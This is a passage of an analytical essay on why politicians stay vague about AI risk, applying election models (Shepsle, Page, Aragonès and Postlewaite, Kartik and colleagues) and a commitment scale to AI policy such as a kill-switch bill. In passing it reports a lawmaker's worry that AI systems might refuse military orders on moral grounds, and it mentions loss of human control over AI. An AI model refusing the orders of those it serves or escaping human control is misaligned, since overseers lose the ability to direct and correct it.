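# When candidates gain from being vague about AI risk, and what that does to binding safety rules

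## What a vague position is and what candidates can be vague about

In the study of elections, strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving voters unsure which policy a candidate would pursue. Political scientists have developed theories of it since the early 1970s, with most examples drawn from taxes, public spending and war. Artificial intelligence is a newer case. American politicians now warn that advanced AI could cause mass harm, often without naming the law they would pass to prevent it. These warnings may win or lose votes, and candidates elected on them must later agree with colleagues on the wording of actual rules.

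Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican in the House of Representatives, has taken both vague and specific positions on AI. He wrote on X that "Congress cannot ignore the realities of AI," Rozen reported for Reuters. He also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

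The post rules out only the view that Congress should leave the subject alone. Someone who wants to ban advanced AI could have written it, and so could someone who wants Congress to override state AI laws so that American firms can move faster. The bill rules out much more, above all letting companies decide whether to build an off switch. A voter who reads the bill knows roughly which companies would have the duty, what the duty is and which department would enforce it, but not whether Moran would also support licensing or a pause.

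### A position as a set of policies

Define a candidate's position, then, as the set of policies that a voter still thinks possible after hearing the candidate. Suppose there are six options for governing the most advanced AI systems: no new rules, voluntary promises by companies, compulsory safety reports, compulsory testing before release, licensing, and a pause in development. A candidate who declares that AI must be safe has excluded none of them, since the backers of all six think their policy safe enough. If she adds that companies should face legal duties, the first two drop out. If she adds that the duty she has in mind is a test before release, one remains. (Voters will think some of the remaining options likelier than others, which is why formal models of ambiguity work with probabilities.)

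*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) measures how many positions real campaign statements leave open. It covers every presidential and vice-presidential debate of 2007 and 2008 and codes 429 statements about the level of taxes on a seven-point scale. A candidate who gave a figure, or promised no change, left one point open. A candidate who promised a cut without saying how much left three. About 48 percent of the statements left one point open, 41 percent left three and 10 percent left four, usually because the candidate would either keep a tax as it was or move it in one direction. Only 1 percent left the whole scale open. This method suits taxes because they are measured in units. AI rules have no such units, so the number of options a statement leaves open depends on who lists the options.

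The two political scientists also distinguish ambiguity in what a candidate says from uncertainty in a voter's mind. In their 2008 survey on government services, 40 percent of respondents had heard no relevant statement from Barack Obama, and 51 percent had heard none from John McCain. Those voters would have been unsure no matter how precisely the candidates had spoken. Strategic ambiguity covers only the uncertainty that a candidate creates on purpose.

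It is hard to tell whether a candidate is being vague on purpose. When debate moderators asked Hillary Clinton about the Alternative Minimum Tax, she would not commit to an approach, saying the matter was "extremely complicated". She may have been evasive or candid, and a candidate who gives the same answer about AI could plausibly be candid, because experts disagree about which rules would work. Repeatedly refusing to answer the same direct question is better evidence of strategy than one vague sentence. Moran's post, for instance, looks evasive only to readers who don't know about his bill.

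### Four ways of being unclear

In the three- and four-point statements from the debates, the candidate is imprecise, giving a direction but not the amount, or a goal but not the means. In 1952 Dwight Eisenhower promised "I shall go to Korea" to end the war there, and Richard Nixon later offered "new leadership" to end the one in Vietnam. Senator Ted Cruz came close to this when he spoke on television about legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". According to Rozen, Cruz was working on a bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Thune would not say when the public might see it.

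Silence leaves voters with whatever they believed beforehand. While seeking the 2016 Democratic nomination, Clinton declined to take a side on the Keystone XL oil pipeline. According to the economist Szembrot, she told a voter who asked directly, "if it is undecided when I become president, I will answer your question". In *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in August that Democrats considering a presidential run were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a pause. Voters can still learn something from this kind of silence, because those who see a candidate avoid a question may guess that the answer would be unpopular.

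A candidate can also tell different audiences different things. Mayhew's *Congress*, a study of how the wish for reelection shapes what members do, describes offices that prepare two form letters on a controversial issue. One is for constituents in favor and the other is for those against, and they are worded so that they do not directly contradict each other. Mayhew also cites Edward Roybal, a California Democrat, who might give a patriotic speech to veterans in the afternoon and an antiwar speech to young Chicanos later the same day. On AI, a candidate might lead technology donors to expect voluntary promises and a parents' group to expect compulsory tests. Each group would have a fairly definite idea of the candidate's position, but no single policy would fit both.

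The last type of position is conditional support, or "yes, if", and how vague it is depends on the condition. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes a letter in which congressional Democrats supported the use of AI in government as long as it complied with existing law, which a court can check. A promise to back safety testing "if it doesn't hurt innovation" is hard to check, because the candidate decides afterwards what counts as hurting innovation. The candidate can therefore sound supportive while remaining free to back or oppose testing later.

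Reversals over time can resemble vagueness. John Kerry voted in 2002 to authorize force in Iraq and renounced the war when he ran for president. Voters may well have ended up confused, but each stance was clear when Kerry took it, so this is better called a change of position.

### Commitment levels

The four forms describe how a politician avoids commitment. A scale from 0 to 5 records how much commitment there is.

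- Level 0 is silence. The Democrats who dodged Sanders's proposal were at 0 on a pause, whatever they had said about AI in general.
- Level 1 is voicing concern. In August 2026 House Democrats warned Speaker Mike Johnson that the most capable models were "a clear risk" to Americans' safety, in a letter on the website of Rep. Casar's office (2026). That warning alone would be level 1.
- Level 2 is saying that government should act. The same letter asked for immediate open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. A hearing is an action, though it changes no company's legal duties. Cruz's talk of legislation also belongs here.
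- Level 3 is naming the instrument. Sanders's call to pause AI development, taken alone, is level 3, and so is a demand for compulsory testing before release.
- Level 4 is backing a specific text, as Lieu and Moran did when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.
- Level 5 is voting for it. For that bill, level 5 would mean a recorded yes on the House floor.

Some statements fall between two levels. Moran's post names Congress, which suggests level 2, but it doesn't call for any particular action, so the lower score is safer. Votes can also be ambiguous. Mayhew notes that a member may vote one way on sending a bill back to committee and the other way on final passage. Still, he thinks evasion is hardest in roll calls, because members cannot avoid building up a record on hundreds of issues.

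The scale measures only how specific a politician has been. A senator who sponsors a mild reporting bill is at level 4, while a colleague who wants to halt AI development may be at level 3. A high score does not imply support for safety rules, since a politician can be just as specific about a bill that repeals them.

The scale also doesn't measure sincerity, so Mayhew's idea of position-taking is useful here. Position-taking is publicly stating a view to please voters or other political actors, whether or not it affects policy. Mayhew contrasts it with credit claiming, in which a member tries to make people believe that he personally got the government to do something. He calls the position-taker "a speaker rather than a doer". The view may concern ends ("the war should be ended immediately") or means (take it to the United Nations), so position-taking can be precise or vague. Sponsoring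 a bill can itself be position-taking if the sponsor gains from having his name on it and does nothing to advance it. It is doubtful that voters notice the difference. One House member said that his constituents had missed his sponsorship of an act and heard only that it might help people. This is a single anecdote from decades ago, but it suggests that a step from level 2 to level 4 may matter more to interest groups and journalists than to most voters.

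### Shared goals and disputed means

A distinction from Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, partly explains why a candidate would stay at level 1. Stokes criticized the model in which parties stand on a single line from left to right and voters choose the nearest one. He argued that on some issues, which he called valence issues, everybody wants the same thing and voters only ask which party they associate with it. On positional issues, voters want different policies, so any clear stand loses some voters. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, use the economy as an example. All voters prefer a strong economy, but whether to raise taxes and benefits or cut them is positional.

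"AI should be safe" is a valence statement, because hardly anyone campaigns for dangerous AI. Licensing, mandatory testing and a pause are positional, because each goes against the interests or priorities of some group, such as developers and their investors, workers who depend on the industry, or voters who care most about staying ahead of China. Moving from level 2 to level 3 therefore usually means moving from a valence statement to a positional one.

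The boundary is less clear when the subject is catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. People who agree that AI should be safe may disagree about whether that danger is real. The Associated Press reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) that in September 2026 President Trump was dismissing the threat while possible Democratic candidates hurried to respond to it. In that setting, even a level 1 statement may hurt a candidate.

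Issue ownership is a party's reputation for handling an issue better than its rival. Petrocik defined handling as "the ability to resolve a problem of concern to voters" (quoted in Stubager and Slothuus 2013). In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996), he argued that candidates stress the problems their party is known for solving, hoping that people will vote based on those problems. He found such patterns in presidential campaigns from 1960 to 1992.

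In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan (2013) used some forty years of American data to test three explanations for a party's reputation for owning an issue. He found that the party that owns an issue puts it first, passing laws and spending money on it. Voters do not especially like that party's policies on the issue, and conditions do not measurably improve when it governs. Egan limits ownership to what he calls consensus issues, on which nearly everyone shares the goal, such as clean air or good schools. This excludes abortion and guns, where no stance improves a party's image with everybody.

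If Egan is right, a party could come to own AI safety, but probably not through warnings alone. It would have to legislate, which means taking positional stands. Neither party had a settled claim to the issue when Sanders and Schneier wrote in October 2025. They cite a Pew poll from that June that found nearly identical levels of concern about AI among Democrats and Republicans. But they thought the parties would likely divide, with Republicans doubtful of any regulation and Democrats stressing consumer protection and corporate power.

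Salience is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice, not what the voter thinks about it. A voter may favor strict AI rules and still decide entirely on grocery prices, in which case a candidate's vagueness about AI won't lose her vote. Candidates can raise an issue's salience by talking about it, but in the model in *The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns*, doing so also informs voters where the party stands. Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, calls AI a "threshold issue" for the next presidential race. This is a commentator's judgment about salience and is little evidence of which policy voters want.

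### Several questions under one word

The question of where a candidate stands on AI has no single answer, because people worry about different things. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, Newsday reported, one member worried about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots, and another about pornographic images made from real people's likenesses. A third feared that AI systems might refuse military orders on moral grounds, and a fourth was concerned about how much energy they use. No single bill would have satisfied all four.

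Five questions recur in American campaigns, and each pairs an easy goal with a harder choice.

| Question | Goal that few voters reject | Choice that divides voters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Powerful AI should not cause disasters | Mandatory testing, licensing or a pause |
| Jobs | People should have stable work | Making AI companies pay for displaced workers |
| Child safety | Chatbots should not harm children | Barring minors from human-like or habit-forming features |
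| Data centers | Towns should have a say in what gets built | Halting construction |
| State or federal control | Companies and citizens should know which rules apply | Preemption: a federal law or order that overrides state laws |

Advice to candidates is more specific on some of these questions than on others. *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a campaign guide from the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, gives talking points on each issue, followed by a list of solutions. Its talking points on jobs are nearly all goals, such as making stable, meaningful work the bedrock of the economy, while those on the most advanced AI systems include policy instruments such as independent audits and mandatory safety testing. A candidate who used only the talking points would be at about level 2 on jobs and level 3 on catastrophic risk.

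Data centers are a positional issue, but opinion is lopsided. The guide reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area. Mayhew's rule of thumb is that candidates should make "ringing declarations" when a constituency solidly agrees and waffle when opinion is divided or uncertain. By that rule, candidates should be clear about a proposed data center and vague about licensing. The 2026 midterm campaigns are a test of that prediction.

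A candidate can be clear about whether states or the federal government should regulate AI and still be vague about what the rules should require. In a November 2025 letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), lawmakers declared their "strong opposition" to any moratorium on state AI laws in the annual defense bill. Their view of who should be allowed to regulate is clear, but a signer could hold it while having no opinion on what a state should demand of an AI developer. Similarly, a candidate on the other side can call for "one national standard" without describing it.

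Reports on the same group of politicians can therefore seem to conflict. In August 2026, Otterbein and Thompson reported that Democratic hopefuls were dodging the question of a pause. In December, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *Where the candidates stand on AI* that the 2028 front-runners had drawn "clear dividing lines". Some of them may have made up their minds in between, but a candidate can also take a clear position on state laws or data centers and remain at level 0 on a pause.

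## Models of when a vague promise wins votes

A vague position might please more people than a clear one because it leaves voters thinking several policies are possible. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that ambiguity "increases the number of voters to whom a party may appeal," a passage that Aragonès and Postlewaite (1999) quote at the start of *Ambiguity in Election Games*. Downs expected both parties in a two-party system to blur their stands on every controversial issue, because neither would be under pressure from a clearer rival to be precise.

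Downs did not ask how a voter who hears a vague promise weighs the chance of getting what she wants against the chance of getting the opposite. Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, pointed out that Downs had looked only at where voters' favorite policies lie. How quickly a voter's satisfaction falls as policy moves away from her favorite also matters, and in Shepsle's model it decides the election.

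### A coin toss against a clear candidate

Shepsle treated a vague position as a lottery, a list of possible policies with a probability attached to each. Voters know the probabilities and choose the candidate who gives them the smaller expected loss. In his main case, an incumbent's record fixes her position at a single point, while her challenger always leaves some doubt. He admitted that this distinction was "somewhat arbitrary", since incumbents can be evasive too.

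In a simple example, AI rules run on a scale from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (a ban on advanced AI). Forty percent of voters want 2 (for example, a light duty to report on safety), 20 percent want 5 (compulsory testing), and 40 percent want 8 (strict licensing). The median voter, with equal numbers of voters on either side, is at 5. One candidate clearly supports 5. The other says only that AI must be under control, and voters think she is equally likely to mean 2 or 8.

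A voter at 2 is three points from the clear candidate. With the vague candidate, he has an even chance of getting the policy he wants or one six points away. The same is true of voters at 8.

| Loss grows with | Loss from the clear candidate, for voters at 2 and 8 | Expected loss from the vague candidate, for the same voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of distance | √3 = 1.73 | ½ × 0 + ½ × √6 = 1.22 | Vague candidate wins 80 to 20 |
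| Distance | 3 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 | Outer voters are indifferent |
| Square of distance | 3² = 9 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 6² = 18 | Clear candidate wins everyone |

The voters at 5 choose the clear candidate in every row, because her position matches theirs exactly and the vague candidate's is three points away however the coin lands. In the middle row, the clear candidate wins 60 to 40 if the indifferent voters split evenly.

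Economists call voters in the top row risk-acceptant because they prefer a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain. Voters in the bottom row are risk-averse. As Aragonès and Postlewaite restate Shepsle's result, the challenger beats an incumbent at the median only if a majority of voters are risk-acceptant and have their favorite policies near the median. Shepsle added in a footnote that the old slogan against changing horses in midstream works when voters are not risk-acceptant on the issue.

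The vague candidate's advantage has limits even in the top row. If 60 percent of voters wanted 5 and the rest split between 2 and 8, the clear candidate would win with at least 60 percent whatever the shape of the loss. Voters must also see the vague candidate's two possible positions as roughly equally likely. With square-root loss, each outer group must think there is at least a 29 percent chance that she is on its side. A single overheard remark to a donor could convince voters that she is 75 percent likely to mean 8, in which case those at 2 would switch to the clear candidate and she would lose 60 to 40.

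Which row fits AI depends partly on whether people think half measures work. Two voters at 8 may be equally worried about catastrophic AI risk and want the same law, but disagree about this. One believes that only a near-ban would prevent a catastrophe, so she may see compulsory testing as barely better than nothing. Most of her loss comes in the first steps away from 8, as with the square root, so she would take the gamble. The other believes that testing removes most of the danger. He loses little if policy moves from 8 to 5 and a great deal if it moves on to 2, so he would take the sure thing.

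The scale is another difficulty, and Shepsle noted that models of this kind usually avoid the question of units. Taxes can be measured in dollars, but nobody can show that testing belongs at 5 rather than 4 on the scale, and moving it can change a voter from risk-averse to risk-acceptant in the model. A pollster could avoid the problem by asking people to choose between testing for certain and a coin toss between reporting and licensing.

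Evidence from past elections gives little support to Shepsle's condition. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, interpret that evidence as showing that voters are on average somewhat risk-averse. Tomz and Van Houweling cite one analysis that found most American voters neutral toward risk, but another that found many Mexican voters willing to take a risk on an untested opposition party. If most voters dislike risk or are indifferent to it, something else must explain why vague candidates are so common.

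### Voters who hear agreement

In the example, every voter read the vague candidate the same way, but real voters may assume that the candidate agrees with them. Tomz and Van Houweling cite psychological research since the 1950s showing that people overestimate both the chance of events they want and how often strangers agree with them.

Suppose each voter takes the vague statement as agreement with his or her own view. The voters at 2, 5 and 8 then all expect a loss of zero from the vague candidate. The outer voters still expect a loss of 1.73, 3 or 9 from the clear candidate, depending on the curve. These voters, 80 percent of the electorate, choose the vague candidate under all three curves, so her advantage no longer depends on voters being risk-accepting. The 20 percent in the middle are indifferent, and if they split evenly, the vague candidate wins 90 to 10.

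A milder bias is enough to make the voter at 2 prefer the vague candidate. With squared loss, he must believe there is more than a 75 percent chance that she agrees with him, because a 25 percent chance of losing 36 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 9. With linear loss, the chance only has to exceed 50 percent.

Party loyalty can reduce the votes a candidate gains from being vague. If the voters at 8 are Democrats, those at 2 are Republicans and the vague candidate is a Democrat, the Republicans may assume that she secretly wants 8. She then keeps the voters at 8 but loses those at 2, and a clear opponent at 5 has the edge in the middle. For this reason, Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, doubted that wishful readings, in which voters assume a vague candidate agrees with them, gain votes overall. Hostile readings, in which voters assume she disagrees, should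 cancel them. Tomz and Van Houweling's experiments found wishful readings but not hostile ones, which favors the vague candidate.

Voters can also reasonably read the same vague promise in opposite ways. Tolvanen (2024), in *On political ambiguity and anti-median platforms*, assumes that the views of voters and candidates are correlated, because the same recession or scandal moves many people at once. A voter who has come to want strict AI rules then has reason to think that an undefined candidate has probably moved the same way, while a voter who has come to distrust regulation has reason to think the candidate probably distrusts it too. A candidate can therefore promise to abandon the middle course without saying in which direction, and win voters at both extremes, even when voters are moderately risk-averse. The strategy is more attractive against a known centrist.

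On AI, such a candidate might campaign against "Washington's failed approach" and let some voters think she means it is too lax and others that it is too strict. She would have trouble in office, because a bill has to make the rules either stricter or looser. Tolvanen gives the example of Austria's Freedom Party, which won almost 27 percent of the vote in 1999 and entered government. It lost many blue-collar supporters over its economic reforms and fell to 10 percent in 2002.

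Callander and Wilson keep the assumption that voters are risk-averse but change how they judge candidates. Their voters rate a candidate partly by distance and partly by comparison with the rival, and a difference counts for more when the candidates are near the voter's own position. In the worked example, if the vague candidate turns out to be at 2, the voter at 2 compares her distance of 0 with the rival's 3. If she turns out to be at 8, he compares 6 with 3. The gap is 3 in both cases, but it counts for more in the first because the candidates are closer to him. Under one formula they offer, the first comparison is worth +0.50 to her and the second −0.17, so the average comparison favors her by 0.17. Whether this outweighs the voter's dislike of risk depends on how much weight he gives to comparison.

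In the model, when voters like vague promises, both candidates make them. Voters then end up with worse policies than they would under a rule that forced both candidates to be clear, so they would gain from the rule even though they like vagueness.

### Strong preferences among three options

Many campaign disputes, including which AI problem deserves the first big law, do not fit on a single scale from lax to strict. Aragonès and Postlewaite built a model for such choices. Their example is an election over which of three cities should become the capital.

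Each voter's favorite option is worth 1, the least favorite 0 and the middle one *x*, a number between 0 and 1. Aragonès and Postlewaite call preferences intense when *x* is below one half, so that the second choice is closer in value to the worst option than to the best. Suppose a third of voters want to start with child safety, a third with jobs and a third with catastrophic risk, and that child safety is the second choice of the other two groups. Child safety then beats either alternative two to one in a head-to-head vote.

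One candidate promises to start with child safety. The other rules that out and leaves voters thinking she is equally likely to start with jobs or catastrophic risk. Each of the three issues is the top priority of a third of voters. Jobs voters value starting with jobs at 1, child safety at *x* and catastrophic risk at 0, so they get *x* from the clear candidate and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 from the vague one. The same holds for catastrophic-risk voters, with the values of jobs and catastrophic risk swapped. If *x* is 0.2, the vague candidate wins both groups, which is two thirds of the vote. If *x* is 0.7, she loses every voter. Voters can prefer the vague candidate without being risk-loving, because there is no compromise between jobs and catastrophic risk that the clear candidate could offer as the "average" of the two.

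Vagueness also wins more easily when voters have intense preferences. With *x* at 0.2, the vague candidate wins if voters are anywhere from 20 to 80 percent sure that she means jobs. This wide range matters because candidates in Aragonès and Postlewaite's model cannot make voters believe whatever they like. Voters will ignore campaign statements that candidates can make without consequence, so candidates need evidence such as a voting record, and that evidence moves voters' beliefs toward what the candidate really wants. Representative Moran, for example, has sponsored a kill-switch bill and could no longer persuade many people that he might oppose all duties on developers.

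Vagueness fails in this model if a majority has the same first choice and a candidate can credibly promise it. It also fails when enough parties compete. Suppose the smallest group of like-minded voters is 10 percent of the electorate and eleven parties are running. At least one party must be getting less than 10 percent, and it would gain by adopting that group's favorite policy outright. Something similar could happen in a crowded primary, where a candidate may do better as the only one who favors a pause than as one of nine who say only that they favor safety. Adding more policies helps vagueness survive, since there may be too few candidates to champion them all. AI policy offers many options, so this effect works against the effect of a crowded field.

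### Changing the subject

Page thought the lottery theory was the wrong kind of explanation. He objected that voters may not be risk-acceptant and that experiments on gambling gave poor support to the assumption that people calculate expected losses. He proposed that candidates are vague about disputed policies because they want voters to think about something else. They talk mostly about peace, prosperity and honesty, which all voters like, and say as little as possible about the policies that divide people.

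Suppose a shared goal earns a candidate +1 from every voter, while a specific AI policy earns +1 from its supporters and −1 from its opponents. If she divides voters' attention equally between the two, her average rating is 1 among supporters and 0 among opponents. If she puts all the attention on the shared goal, everyone rates her at 1, so being specific lowers her rating among opponents without raising it among supporters.

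Page's explanation turns the previous section's distinction between valence and positional issues into a strategy. It implies that candidates will talk at length about keeping children safe or staying ahead of China, and mention licensing only when asked. This helps distinguish it from the lottery models, because a candidate in those models wants voters to think about licensing and wonder where she stands, while Page's candidate would rather they didn't think about it.

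Page's explanation depends on candidates controlling what voters think about, and he conceded that they control it only partly. Opponents, journalists and events draw attention to issues that a candidate would prefer to leave alone. Shepsle repeats the advice of Boies Penrose, a Pennsylvania party boss, to keep Warren Harding at home during the 1920 presidential campaign because somebody was sure to ask him questions on tour. An AI accident shortly before an election would similarly press candidates to say what they would do about AI risk.

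### Candidates with something to protect

In the models so far, being vague helps candidates win votes. Some candidates may be vague even though voters dislike it, because they gain something else from it.

Aragonès and Neeman (1996), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, assume that politicians value freedom once in office. A candidate's payoff is her chance of winning multiplied by the value of the office, which includes an extra amount for every promise she has not made. For example, if the office is worth 10 and the freedom left by a vague platform is worth 2, a clear platform with a 50 percent chance of winning gives her 0.5 × 10 = 5, while a vague one with a 45 percent chance gives her 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, so she stays vague. If the office is worth 50, the payoffs are 25 and 23.4, so she chooses the clear platform.

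In the model, both candidates first choose an ideology and then decide how vague to be. If they care most about winning office, both adopt the position they believe the median voter wants and compete by being clear. If they care more about freedom, they choose different ideologies and both stay vague. Neither moves closer to the other, because the rival would respond by being more specific, and the candidate who moved would have to do the same. For AI, this implies that competition should push the two parties toward specifics while they are close together on the issue. If they move apart, as Sanders and Schneier expected, each could be vaguer.

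Aragonès and Neeman add that a vague winner can settle the details in lobbyists' favor after the election, in return for support or money. AI developers care a great deal about details such as which models a testing law covers, so a candidate who leaves those open has something to bargain with.

In *The Politics of Ambiguity*, Alesina and Cukierman (1990) model incumbents who hide their preferences. An officeholder wants policies close to her own ideal, but voters infer her preferences from what they see and may not reelect her if they dislike what they infer. She therefore compromises on policy and, under some conditions, also chooses procedures that make her preferences harder to identify. Choosing such procedures can benefit her even if voters are risk-averse. Only the incumbent can be vague in this model, so it doesn't cover a contest between two newcomers.

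For AI, the prediction is more about how incumbents govern than about what they say in speeches. An incumbent with something to hide would prefer a private agreement with companies to a roll-call vote. She would also prefer a statute that tells an agency to set "appropriate" safety standards to one that sets the standards itself. By voting for the vaguer statute, she could even reach level 5 on the commitment scale without voters knowing how strict a rule she wanted.

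Candidates may also be vague because they do not know what voters want. Glazer (1990), in *The Strategy of Candidate Ambiguity*, shows that when neither candidate knows where the median voter stands, both may prefer vagueness to the risk of announcing something unpopular. The incentive is stronger if one candidate's announcement would help the other work out what voters think. This seems to fit AI licensing, since most people have never had to form a view on it. The first candidate to take a position would risk losing votes, and her opponent could learn from the reaction. This reason for vagueness should weaken as polls and elections reveal where voters stand.

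### Donors, primaries and party members

Candidates must satisfy donors as well as voters. In *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections* (Alesina and Holden, 2008), donors hold more extreme views than the median voter, and their money pays for campaigning that wins over undecided voters. Moving toward the center gains a candidate votes directly but loses donations, while moving toward the donors does the reverse.

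Now suppose voters and donors don't know exactly what a candidate wants. On the 0 to 10 scale, one candidate privately favors 5 and another favors 8, and both promise "strong safeguards", which could mean anything from 5 to 8. The promise lets the first candidate raise money from safety donors who hope she favors 8, and lets the second keep moderate voters who hope she favors 5, so each would lose some of that support if she stated her real position.

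The result is fragile, because in Alesina and Holden's basic setup, where the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, the two kinds of candidate cannot both gain from sharing one vague platform. Both can gain when the chance of winning is highest for a candidate with an in-between reputation. Alesina and Holden suspect that this requires increasing returns to campaign money, as when a campaign must pay for an office and television time before its spending has any effect. Money would then matter most to candidates who can almost afford a serious campaign. Wealthy groups on several sides of AI policy have entered American elections, so the theory may apply, but donors with strong views are not enough to guarantee vague candidates.

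Primaries give candidates a separate reason to be vague. A primary candidate does not know whom she would face in the general election, and a vague platform lets her choose a position later. Economists call the benefit of being able to wait option value. Neither party has a nominee for 2028, so the Democrats who avoided Senator Sanders's proposal for a pause did not know whom they would face. In the model without donors, this reason disappears if the other party's nominee is already known at the time of the primary. Alesina and Holden also note that a long voting record is a liability for a presidential candidate because it reveals what she wants. A senator who has voted on an AI bill has less room to be vague than a governor who never had to vote on one.

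Party members can have the same effect as donors. They know their leader better than the public does, and often want something further from the center. Suppose members think their leader's position on AI is between 7 and 9, the typical member is at 8, and the typical voter outside the party is at 5. If the leader promises exactly 6, the squared loss is 4 for the member and 1 for the outside voter. If she instead promises "something between 4 and 8", members combine this with what they already believe and conclude that she means 7 to 8, so their expected loss falls to about 0.33. Outside voters, who have no prior idea of her views, spread their guesses evenly over the whole range, so their expected loss rises to about 2.33.

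A candidate who makes a wide promise loses a little support from the public and gains a lot from her party, even though both groups dislike risk. She gains more the further her party's members are from the public, so leaders of parties far from the center should be the vaguest. A party whose activists want a pause and whose other voters want cheap, useful AI would be an obvious example.

### Leaving room for new information

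Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton (2017) argue in *Electoral ambiguity and political representation* that voters can benefit from vagueness, whereas in most of the other models it looks like a trick, or at least a drawback that voters tolerate. The winner learns something relevant after the election, and a promise that allows several policies lets her respond to it. But she can also use that freedom to pursue her own preferences.

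In a model from slides that Kartik and colleagues presented in 2015, each candidate promises a set of policies and must choose from that set if she wins. Voters want the policy best suited to the new information. Each candidate wants a policy a fixed distance from that one, and voters know this distance, called her bias. A candidate with no bias should have complete freedom, one with an extreme bias should have none, and one in between should have a range of policies with a limit on the side toward which she leans.

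Suppose, for example, that the right level of AI rules is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the candidate always prefers rules 2.5 points laxer than the right level. If she promises exactly 5, voters' expected squared loss is 8.33, because 5 is often wrong. If she has complete freedom, even to repeal existing rules, she always sets them 2.5 points too low, for a loss of 6.25. The best arrangement for voters is a promise never to go below 2.5, which reduces the loss to 4.17, half the loss from an exact promise.

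So a vague promise that serves voters sets a minimum or a maximum. Kartik and colleagues cite Barack Obama's 2008 promise that no family earning under $250,000 would see a tax increase, and a British Conservative promise to raise health funding by at least £8 billion. Both left much open but ruled out the change that voters feared from that party. A promise that "AI must be safe" sets no such limit. Under the model, a promise of "at least independent testing, and more if the evidence calls for it" would serve voters better.

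Competition does not produce the right amount of freedom, except in special cases such as two candidates with equal and opposite biases. If one candidate is closer to the voters than the other, she can widen her platform somewhat and still win, so she widens it until voters only just prefer her. In a 2017 column, *Does fortune favour the vague in election campaigns?*, Kartik and colleagues therefore expected the British Conservatives, then ahead in the polls, to offer fewer details than their opponents. The vaguer candidate tends to win in this model, but she wins because she is more moderate, and her lead allows her to be vague. When vague candidates win elections where AI risk is an issue, their vagueness may likewise be a result of their lead rather than the cause of their victory.

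This argument seems to suit fast-moving technology, because a candidate elected today will deal with systems that do not exist yet, and a promise tied to a particular size of AI model may be out of date before she can keep it. But several of the theoretical model's assumptions hold less well for AI than for taxes.

- The winner has to receive the information. Tax receipts reach the Treasury anyway, but much of what a government needs to know about the most advanced systems sits inside the companies that build them. Without a duty to report or to test, a flexible winner may learn little that she could use.
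- Voters have to know the candidate's bias. Few politicians have a long record on AI, so voters cannot easily tell whom to trust with wide discretion.
- The promise has to bind. A winner who can ignore her floor has complete freedom.
- In the model, rules that are too lax cost voters as much as rules that are equally too strict. If a lax rule could allow an irreversible disaster, voters should want a higher floor.

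The discretion also has to belong to someone who can act on it. A member of Congress who stayed vague in order to adapt must still get a bill through both chambers every time the technology changes. A law can provide that flexibility better. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, fixes the duty on developers but would let the government decide when to issue emergency orders in response to events. The argument from new information therefore supports flexible statutes and candidates who name an instrument but leave the technical thresholds open. It gives much less support to candidates who only voice concern.

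Conditional promises would work better still if candidates could make them. Kartik and colleagues calculate that voters would get exactly the policy they want if a candidate could commit to a different response for each possible discovery, but they rule this out as unrealistic. AI policy may allow a rough version, such as a promise to halt the release of any system that fails a defined test. The candidate would have to define the test before the election, which raises the same problem as "yes, if" promises.

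### When each model predicts vagueness

Two of the explanations give opposite predictions about extreme candidates. In the model of party members, a leader far from the center is vaguer because she has a wider gap to cover. Kartik and colleagues find that candidates become less ambiguous as their preferences move further apart, because voters will not trust them with discretion. Sanders fits the second prediction because he called for a pause while likelier presidential nominees avoided the subject, though as a senator with no primary ahead of him he also has less to lose. The table lists what to look for in other cases.

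| Explanation | Predicts vagueness when | Predicts clarity when |
|---|---|---|
| Shepsle: voters gamble | Most voters prefer a gamble to the middle policy for certain | Voters are risk-averse, or a majority wants what the clear candidate offers |
| Tolvanen: each end hears agreement | Voters expect undefined candidates to think as they do, and the rival is a known centrist | The candidate's real view is known |
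| Callander and Wilson: voters compare | Comparison with the rival counts heavily | Voters judge each candidate alone and are risk-averse |
| Aragonès and Postlewaite: intense preferences | Second choices are little consolation, and no option has a majority | There are enough candidates to take every clear position |
| Page: changing the subject | The goal is shared, the means are disputed and the candidate can steer attention | Events or opponents force the disputed policy into view |
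| Alesina and Cukierman: hidden preferences | An incumbent's own views could cost her reelection | Voters can see exactly what she did |
| Aragonès and Neeman: freedom in office | Candidates value a free hand and have distinct ideologies | Winning matters far more than what comes after |
| Glazer: unknown voters | Neither candidate knows what the median voter wants | Polls or earlier elections have settled the question |
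| Alesina and Holden: donors and primaries | Donors are more extreme than voters and money has increasing returns, or the general-election opponent is unknown | The candidate has a long voting record |
| Party members against the electorate | Members want something far from what the public wants | Members and the public agree |
| Kartik and colleagues: new information | The facts will change after the election and voters trust the candidate's aims | The candidate's views are far from the voters' |

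## Experiments on how voters respond to vague candidates

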